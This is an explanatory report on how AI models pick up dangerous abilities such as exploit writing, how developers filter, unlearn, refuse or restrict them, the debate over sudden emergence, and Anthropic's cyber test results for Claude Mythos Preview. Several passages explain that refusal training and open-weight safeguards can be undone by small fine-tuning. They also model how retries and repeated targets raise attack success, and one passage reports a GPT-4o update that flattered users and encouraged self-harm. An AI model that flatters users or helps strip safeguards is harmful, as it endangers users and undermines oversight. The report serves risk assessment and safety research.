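# Whether AI Systems Acquire Dangerous Capabilities Unintentionally, and Whether Developers Remove Them Before Release

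## What counts as an unintended capability, and what counts as removing one

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn their abilities from data instead of having programmers write them in one by one. Some of these abilities turn out to be dangerous. A model that can explain virology to a student may also be able to help someone misuse a virus, and a model that repairs software may also be able to break into it. Developers test for such abilities before release. When they find one, their possible responses differ a good deal in how much they change the model itself.

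In public debate, people who call an ability "unintended" may mean that nobody foresaw it, that nobody trained for it, or that nobody wanted it. They also call an ability "removed" when the model has stopped showing it, though the model often still has it. For safety purposes, a capability is what a model can do when someone competently tries to make it do so, whether or not it normally would.

### How a model learns things nobody listed

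A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly the simple computing units in a network affect one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model tries to predict this data piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

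Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Human raters may decide which answers are good, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check. The last stage is deployment, when the developer adds a chat window, web access, filters and other components around the model and opens the whole system to users. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5.

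A model can acquire skills in this process without anyone listing them. Suppose the training text includes an engineer's note that begins "The program crashes on long file names because". A model that knows something about how programs store text will predict the rest of the sentence better than one that doesn't, so training pushes the weights towards encoding that knowledge. The same happens with every chemistry paper and court judgment in the collection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

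Reinforcement learning on coding tasks has a similar side effect. The model earns a reward when the program it repaired passes its tests. Attempts pass more tests when the model reads unfamiliar code closely, guesses where the fault lies and checks the guess, so training strengthens these skills even though it doesn't reward them directly. The model can then use them on any other task with the same structure.

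Abilities may also come from combining different areas of knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warned in a 2025 report that a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which is a problem alone, and so help with a harmful synthesis. The report does not document a case of this happening. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question how far dangerous abilities arise in practice from data that has passed a safety filter. They add that no theory yet predicts which abilities a given training dataset will produce.

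### Three meanings of "unintended"

An ability is *not predicted* when forecasters did not foresee it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the most widely used definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack, larger models have, and nobody could have forecast by extending the trend from the smaller models. The survey also records a looser usage, in which "emergent" covers everything a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict text. Under that usage, almost all of a pre-trained model's abilities are emergent, including grammar, so calling an ability emergent no longer implies that it was surprising.

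An ability can be *not trained for*, meaning that the developer aimed no data set or reward at it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes this from sudden improvement with scale, and cautions that with so much training data it is extremely hard to say which abilities should be surprising. The claim that an ability was not trained for is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the data may still have taught it. If the pre-training text contains thousands of published write-ups of security flaws, a model that finds security flaws has been trained on the subject, even though nobody planned it.

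And an ability can be *not wanted*, which is a fact about people's aims and can change from one user to the next.

A capability can be trained for, predicted or wanted without being all three. Suppose a company trains a model on broken programs and rewards it only when its repair works. The model has to locate a fault before it can repair it, so it becomes good at finding faults. The company did not train specifically for that skill, but any programmer could have predicted it, and the company welcomes it because customers want their faults found. The company does not want the same skill used when someone asks the model for a flaw that would let an intruder into somebody else's software. Other combinations are possible. If the company had trained the model on practice break-ins to sell a security-testing tool, the hacking ability would be trained for and predicted, but still unwanted when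 a criminal used it. If a larger version of the model began to translate forty-year-old programs into a modern language, everyone would welcome the ability, though perhaps nobody would have predicted it.

The example is close to what developers now report. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for its hacking skills, and that the same gains that help it patch software flaws also help it write exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to take control of a system. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has been more guarded. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute said that if hacking skill is a byproduct of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases in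 that skill could follow quickly.

A developer can avoid an ability it trained for by dropping that training, but this doesn't work for an ability that came with general skill. An ability that nobody predicted will be found only if somebody tests for it.

### What a developer can do about a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. If they make little effort, a strong model can look harmless. Many developers also set capability thresholds in advance, levels of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards or a halt.

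Six responses are then open to them. They can also be combined, and usually are.

| Response | Changes the weights? | Changes what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: leave the dangerous material out of training | Yes, from the start | Yes, unless the model can work the ability out from what remains |
| Unlearning: alter the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge | Yes | That is the aim; how far it succeeds is in dispute |
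| Refusal training: teach the model to decline harmful requests | Yes | No, only what it tends to do |
| Safeguard classifier: a separate system reads requests and answers and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones | No | No |
| Access limits: only vetted users get the model, or get its riskier functions | No | No |
| Withholding: do not release the model | No | No |

Data filtering is the most direct of these and among the most awkward to carry out. A person or program has to sort every document as harmful or harmless, but much of science can be used for both good and harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which a model needs to help with vaccines. Early results with filtering in biology are encouraging, but Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful skills are as closely intertwined as attack and defence in computer security.

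Refusal training is the response most often mistaken for removal, because it changes the weights and the model stops answering. According to the Forum's report, current safety training modifies "surface-level behaviors" and leaves the underlying capabilities intact. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the training.

Classifiers and access limits let a developer keep a useful ability but restrict its use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines an arrangement in which the public gets a version of the model without the dangerous ability, while researchers who have passed a review reach the full version through a separate, secured connection. It also describes switching a suspicious conversation to a weaker model. But Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards still succeed at a high rate, though less often than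 they did. And even when the developer withholds the full model from the public, it remains on the developer's own machines, where someone might steal it.

According to the Forum, developers in mid-2025 relied more on measures applied after deployment than on unlearning and other experimental ways of limiting ability, because the post-deployment measures could be implemented and assessed more reliably. In the table's terms, developers mostly relied on responses that leave the ability in place.

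### Telling removal from suppression

Silence proves little. A model that gives no useful answer about a dangerous subject may know nothing about it, or it may know a great deal and have learned to keep quiet, and an ordinary test gives the same score in both cases. What separates them is the cost of getting the ability back. Google DeepMind's document states the standard: removal is complete when restoring the ability costs about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. Anything well short of that is suppression. As a ratio,

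removal ratio = cost of restoring the ability ÷ cost of teaching it to a model that never had it

A value near 1 means removal and a value near 0 means suppression.

Suppose it costs $100,000 to teach a skill to a model that has never had it. A developer uses refusal training on one version of a capable model, unlearning on another, and data filtering before training on a third. All three then score zero on a test of the skill, and testers try to restore it by fine-tuning. This costs $300 for the version with refusal training, a ratio of 0.003 to the cost of teaching the skill from scratch. It costs $15,000 for the version that went through unlearning, a ratio of 0.15, so unlearning had some effect, but most of the knowledge was evidently still there. It costs $95,000 for the version trained on filtered data, a ratio of 0.95, which can fairly be called removal. The three methods may rank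 differently in real cases.

Researchers have drawn similar distinctions between suppressing a capability and removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes three levels of unlearning, from lowest to highest: behavioural suppression, partial weakening of the model's internal representations, and true forgetting. It places most of the common unlearning methods at the lowest level. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) treats a model that never learned the capability as the ideal, and its main measure is how well a model resists relearning the capability after treatment.

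Both costs in the ratio are hard to measure. The measured cost of restoring an ability is the cost of the cheapest method anyone has tried. If one tester restores it for $95,000, a cleverer tester may do it next month for $900, so the test can disprove a claim of removal but never fully prove one. The cost of teaching the ability is hard to measure because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and few developers will build a second one without certain documents just for comparison. Developers have to estimate from smaller or similar models instead.

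A high ratio also doesn't guarantee safety. If anyone can teach a model the skill from scratch for $200, an attacker can undo even a perfect removal for $200. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can sometimes restore the missing knowledge by including it in the text they give the model. A modest ratio can still be useful. According to Google DeepMind's document, raising the cost of restoration even part of the way reduces risk, above all for models whose weights outsiders cannot access.

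True removal has a drawback as well, since it can take away useful skills. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines it as making a model match one retrained without the chosen data. If that data also contributed to a useful skill, the model must lose that skill too. A method that keeps the skill may be very useful, but under this definition it is suppression or editing. In the software company's case, a model that had truly lost the ability to find faults would be poor at repairing them. However, the definition concerns data rather than the abilities that matter for safety. A model could match the retrained one exactly and still be dangerous if the retrained one would have worked out the dangerous skill from other material.

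### Why open weights change the answer

A model is closed if its developer keeps it private or lets people use it only through an app or an API, a connection by which other programs send it requests. A few developers who offer such access also let customers fine-tune the model under supervision. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues describe the benefits of open weights: researchers can examine the model, people with little money can adapt it to a minority language or a medical practice, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

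Half of the measures in the table above also stop working once users can download the weights. A classifier that the developer runs on its own servers is not included in the download, and if the developer supplies one with the weights, the user can leave it switched off. The developer can no longer limit access, and nobody can monitor how all the copies are used. Only the effects of training on the weights remain, and users can retrain the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open models resist misuse.

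Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using and sharing it, and fixes reach only the people who choose to install them.

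A developer of open weights therefore has to assess more than the model it built. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering the whole range of versions that others might make, and treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. Testers retrain the model to restore or increase its harmful abilities, so that the developer can see the worst case while it can still withhold the weights. This in effect measures the numerator of the removal ratio. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive retraining by an attacker with enough data and effort, so the practical aim is to make the retraining onerous enough that few attackers will finish it.

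There is little time to work this out, because advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A dangerous ability that one company now keeps behind classifiers and vetted accounts may soon be available in an open-weight model without those safeguards.

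## The dispute over abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Before training a large language model, a developer can estimate fairly accurately how well it will predict text. Predicting whether it will be able to add long numbers, pass a law exam or break into a computer network is much harder, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about why. Some think that certain abilities appear abruptly when models reach a certain size, while others think that the abilities grow gradually and only look abrupt because of how researchers test for them. The answer affects how much warning developers can expect before a model gains a dangerous ability.

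### The claims of 2022

The usual definition of an emergent ability, one that appears unforeseen in larger models, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues gathered published test results for several families of models, each with broadly the same design in a range of sizes. On some tasks, several successively larger models in a family did no better than random guessing, and then a still larger one did far better. They measured size by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

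| Task | Model family | Parameters at which scores left chance | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Mathematical word problems, with the working written out first | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
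| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These sizes can vary from one family of models to another. Chinchilla, a later model, beat chance on exam questions with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, though its training took about as much computation. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in the BIG-Bench collection, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

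*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had already described how overall performance can improve predictably as models grow while ability at a particular task rises suddenly. Researchers measure overall performance by the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. As developers add parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve that holds over several orders of magnitude. But on three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

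Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict, so its score on them can jump while its average performance across all the text barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities might emerge in the same way, without showing up first in smaller models. People also use the word "appear" loosely. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition appears in the 13-billion-parameter model, though by Ganguli and colleagues' figures that model still got 92% of the sums wrong.

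### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a smooth curve

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the loss falls smoothly with size, then the chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly as well. But a test of addition usually gives a point only if every digit is correct. If *p* is the chance of getting one token right and the answer has *k* tokens, then

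chance of a fully correct answer ≈ *p*ᵏ

average number of wrong tokens ≈ *k*(1 − *p*)

As *p* rises, the first quantity stays close to zero over a wide range of *p* and then climbs steeply, while the second falls steadily. The climb is steeper for longer answers.

The same arithmetic applies to any task made of steps. Take a task with ten steps, all equally hard, and suppose that a developer builds five models of increasing size:

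| Chance of success at each step | Average number of failed steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first two models, the chance of success at each step rises by 20 percentage points, but the chance of finishing the task rises by only about 10. Between the last two, the chance of success at each step rises by only 4 points, but the chance of finishing rises by 30. Each model made fewer mistakes than the one before, but someone who looked only at finished tasks would conclude that the largest models had acquired a new ability.

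Small test sets exaggerate the effect. The first model in the table finishes the task about 6 times in 1,000. If a tester gives it 100 problems, there is about a 55% chance that it will solve none of them. With 5,000 problems, the tester would expect about 30 successes. A 100-problem test cannot produce a score between zero and 1%, so all models with success rates in that range are likely to look equally incapable.

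Schaeffer and colleagues tested both predictions on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored answers as simply right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. They then added more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance under right-or-wrong scoring.

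They also reviewed the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench. Over 92% of these had appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures. One gives a point only when the answer exactly matches the target, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With some 220 tasks, about 40 measures for each and about 10 model families, a few sharp jumps could occur by chance. Finally, they made "abilities" appear suddenly in small image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough pass mark.

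Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They noted that exact scoring can hide steady progress, and they found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among models whose scores were near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, which require one answer rather than a series of correct steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. If a model raises its probability for the correct option from 5% to 24%, it may still prefer a wrong one, so its score doesn't improve. They rescored one model family, LaMDA, with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and its jumps disappeared.

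According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claim only that some reported ones appear to be products of the analysis. Their formula assumes that mistakes at different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is false.

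### Evidence that some jumps are real

If scoring caused all the jumps, then a graded score should remove them. Several groups have since found cases where it doesn't.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained more briefly. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

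They write this as a rule. With performance measured from the level of random guessing,

performance = *f*(*L*) if *L* < *η*, and 0 otherwise

where *L* is the loss, *η* is the threshold and *f* rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters *N* roughly as *L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*, where *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove and *N*₀ and *α* are constants. Putting the two together, the ability appears once *N* exceeds *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*). So a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size to anyone who varies only the size.

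Du and colleagues then repeated the exam tests with graded measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer also stayed at chance until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain that it can improve without a model learning anything about the subject. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), while a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets 2. A model can therefore go from 2 to 0.75 merely by becoming less sure of its mistakes. The models above the loss threshold were improving only in this way. This weakens the part of the 2023 critique that relied on the Brier score, although Du and colleagues examined their own models and not LaMDA.

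Most researchers studying scaling train one model at each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines their starting weights and the order of their training data. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they could pass only if they had learned a method that also works on longer numbers. At many sizes, the 200 models fell into two groups, one that solved most of the problems and one that failed most of them, with few models in between.

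As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. But the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the most common result. On a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues could pick one random seed for which performance rose steadily with size and another for which it jumped. The models still split into successful and failing groups when right-or-wrong scoring was replaced with a graded measure based on the loss.

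This result fits neither side of the dispute very well. Each model either had the method or lacked it, so the jump was real, but it did not happen at one particular size. No model below a certain size succeeded, and the size at which most models succeeded was much larger.

Because training large language models hundreds of times was impractical, Zhao and colleagues took two already trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers to random values and continued the training, 80 times for each mixture of data. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the smaller model again split into two groups, while the larger model performed around chance or better every time. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice form at all, which is a much more basic skill than knowing the answers.

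Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change inside the model. They tested Pythia, a set of openly available models with copies saved throughout training, on elementary tasks. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each with different random seeds. In one task, the model is given a sequence of digits, then the beginning of the same sequence, and has to continue it. At the two largest sizes, all ten models could do this by the end of training, but at smaller sizes some never could. The ability appeared at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared abruptly even on a graded measure, the probability of the correct next token.

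The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model uses to predict the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which can focus on different earlier tokens. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterward, one head attended to the previous token and another to the place in the text the model needed to copy from.

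Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether these patterns caused the ability. They took the last copy of the model saved before the jump, gave it the same text, and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the first copy saved after the jump. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did, so it evidently already had everything else the task required. However, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run, so the intervention brought the ability forward by only a small fraction of training.

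The researchers also trained small models on artificial puzzles where they knew the correct pattern in advance. In the hardest version of one puzzle, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the right places, the models learned almost immediately. The finding suggests that size helps partly because more attention heads may give a model more chances to find the right pattern.

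All this evidence comes from small models, so it supports only cautious conclusions. The largest Pythia model in the experiment has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Baherwani and colleagues say that their tasks are elementary and that they don't know whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Breaking into a computer takes many skills. If models acquire these at different times, the combined ability might grow quite smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. Or it might appear only once the model has the last of them. The experiments don't show which is more common, and the October 2026 text *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

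### Why a gradual gain in skill can still produce a sudden danger

The 2023 critique is not a reason to worry less that a larger model will suddenly become dangerous, though some readers took it that way. Even if the jumps were products of the scoring, many real tasks are themselves all-or-nothing. An intruder who has to get through ten stages to reach a hospital's records gets no records if he fails at the tenth. All-or-nothing scoring can mislead a scientist who wants to know how a network learns, but it is the right measure for such tasks, so the last column of the table above is the relevant one here. That column rises steeply however smoothly the skill improves.

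The rise is steeper for attacks with more steps. With 40 steps, a success rate of 0.90 per step gives a 1.5% chance of completing the attack. At 0.95 the chance is 13%, at 0.98 it is 45%, and at 0.99 it is 67%. The jump in exploit writing that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview may partly reflect this effect, since a working exploit needs several things to all go right.

Real attacks depart from this arithmetic in a few ways, not all of which delay the danger. For example, an agent that notices a failed step can try again. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the agent gets a second try at every step, its chance of completing each step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. A model that only got better at noticing its own errors could therefore become much more dangerous without becoming more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

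An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. With a success rate of 11% and 20 independent targets, the chance of getting into at least one is about 90%. A model that looks unreliable in a test may therefore be good enough for an attacker who doesn't care which target they get into. Rare successes that small tests miss may matter for the same reason. A 1-in-1,000 success rate is serious if attempts cost little and nobody notices them, though it is of little use to an attacker if every failure alerts the defenders.

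The steps are rarely equally hard, either. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 2% of the time at the remaining one. It completes the whole attack about 2% of the time. If a larger model, or the same one after more training, succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time, the success rate for the whole attack rises to 82%. The explanations in the dispute combine in this case. A sudden gain in one skill, of the sort that Baherwani and colleagues observed, would cause a sudden gain in completed attacks, while a test that averaged over all ten steps would show only a modest improvement, from about 89% to 98%.

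Whether an ability deserves the name "emergent" therefore matters less for safety. *Large Language Models and Emergence* argues that abruptness has little to do with emergence in the technical sense, and that "learning" adequately describes most of the reported cases. When a developer calls a dangerous ability emergent, a word Z.ai used about its model GLM-5.3, readers cannot tell from the word alone whether the ability appeared gradually or suddenly.

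### Can developers forecast a particular ability?

Smooth measures should at least help with forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend graded scores, or very large test sets if a developer prefers strict scores. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would divide it into steps and measure how often a series of smaller models succeeds at each. The developer would then extend the trend for each step to the size of the planned model and calculate the chance of completing them all.

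Calculating the chance of completing a whole attack from the success rate of each step magnifies any error. Suppose the forecast success rate for each step of a 40-step attack is 0.95, give or take 0.03. That would be a very good forecast by the standards of the field, but it puts the chance of completing the attack anywhere between 4% and 45%. A developer could conclude from the same forecast that the model will be nearly harmless or that it will succeed almost half the time. Wei and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem in 2022. They could see the loss on a task improving in small models, but could not predict from this the model size at which the strict score would rise sharply.

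Forecasting from the loss has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to find the threshold first. A developer can predict the loss of a planned model quite well, and Du and colleagues show that the loss largely determines performance. But the 28 of their models that had at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text all stayed close to chance on the four late-appearing tasks. A forecaster with only these models would have predicted no improvement. The threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other developers' models either, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

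Researchers have tried to get round these problems in several ways. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists the main ones:

- PassUntil has a model attempt a problem again and again until it succeeds, so that even very rare successes in small models give a number to extrapolate.
- FLP predicts the loss from the planned amount of computation, and then the performance from the loss.
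- Proxy tasks are related tasks on which small models already score above chance.
- Parametric laws are curves of a chosen mathematical form that researchers fit to the scores of smaller models.

The survey also cautions that the link between loss and performance can break down entirely when the test material differs from the training text. It adds that when a test mixes easy and hard questions, scores on some can fall as models grow while scores on others rise, so the average stays flat and hides both trends.

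Fine-tuning can also give early warning. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 research by Snell, Wallace and others, who fine-tuned models on a task that normally only larger models can do and found that in some cases the ability appeared at a smaller size. The smaller models may have had the capacity all along, but ordinary training may have included too few examples of the task. A developer could check for a dangerous ability by deliberately training a small model on it and measuring how well it performs. This is similar to the adversarial fine-tuning that testers use on finished open-weight models, but it happens earlier.

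Research from 2025 and 2026 has made the requirements for forecasting clearer and, if anything, more demanding. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both how likely a training run is to produce the ability and how well the model will perform if it does. Estimating that likelihood takes many runs at each model size. They used 200 or more for tiny models, and call the same approach prohibitively expensive for large ones. A developer who trains one small pilot model that lacks an ability can't easily tell whether all models of that size lack it or whether this one lacks it by chance.

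Other recent methods monitor a model during training. The survey mentions one that tracks how consistently a model routes inputs through its components. Baherwani and colleagues cite another, by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), which detects breakthroughs hidden by a smooth loss curve. Such methods might help a developer notice that a model has changed, perhaps early enough to pause training and test it. But they do not predict when a change will happen, and a sudden change in the training curve need not be dangerous.

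The experiments described here tested arithmetic, exam questions, grammar and copying, and none confirmed a prediction that a dangerous ability would appear at a particular model size. Forecasts have been wrong even for ordinary abilities. When GPT-3 failed to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. PaLM later managed the task without that design change, because it was larger. If the task had been dangerous, a safety plan based on that diagnosis would have focused on the wrong kind of model.

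Forecasting also requires knowing which abilities to look for. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can ask these models about anything, so developers may not know about a whole area of competence until someone happens to try it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found prompts that got the game to discuss any subject, which in effect gave them the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Better scaling curves would not have helped the game's makers, because the abilities were already in the model.

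## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability without explicit hacking training

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model is general-purpose, but in a few weeks of testing it had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning.

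Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, write that the company "did not explicitly train" it to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic has published enough about this model and its predecessors for outsiders to test only part of that claim.

### What the tests measured

To take over a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write code that exploits it. Many older tests only require the model to show that a flaw is real. CyberGym, for example, uses 1,507 flaws that people had already found in open-source programs. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the original program but not the repaired version. Such a crash doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the machine.

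Anthropic's Firefox test goes further. It uses 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6, until then the company's best model, had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. The model being tested is given one group and has to write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere, which JavaScript alone cannot do. It gets five attempts at each group, for a total of 250.

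In another internal test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 points where data enters a program, across roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer benchmarks, both led by university researchers, that concentrate on exploits. One of them, ExploitBench, takes 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and divides the work of exploiting each one into 16 abilities in five tiers. On the lowest tiers, the model has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. Further up, it has to escape the walled-off memory in which V8 keeps a web page's data. At the top, it has to be able to run any code in the V8 process, which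 in a browser is like controlling an entire tab. A program checks every ability and repeats the harder checks with the memory arranged differently, so an exploit that works only by luck fails.

ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) and other open-source programs. Each attempt is scored pass or fail. To pass, the model must run code that the target's security should have blocked and use it to fetch a secret string, all within two hours. The standard version switches off some common defences, whereas ExploitBench leaves V8's defences on.

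| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crashing the program through the described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox | A working exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Crash severity | Complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Running any code in the V8 process | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
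| ExploitGym | Fetching the secret through the intended flaw | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is modest on tests that require only a crash, but much larger on tests that require control of the target. The severity test shows the same pattern. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at the two lowest tiers, but Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 only once and never went higher. Steady gains at each step of a long task would produce this pattern.

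The Firefox result needs the most qualification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, explains that almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models but generally made only partial progress, as the Understanding AI newsletter article *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out. In total, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a further barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's machine.

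### What outside testers found

Anthropic itself ran all the Mythos Preview trials in the table, although the makers of ExploitBench verified its results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

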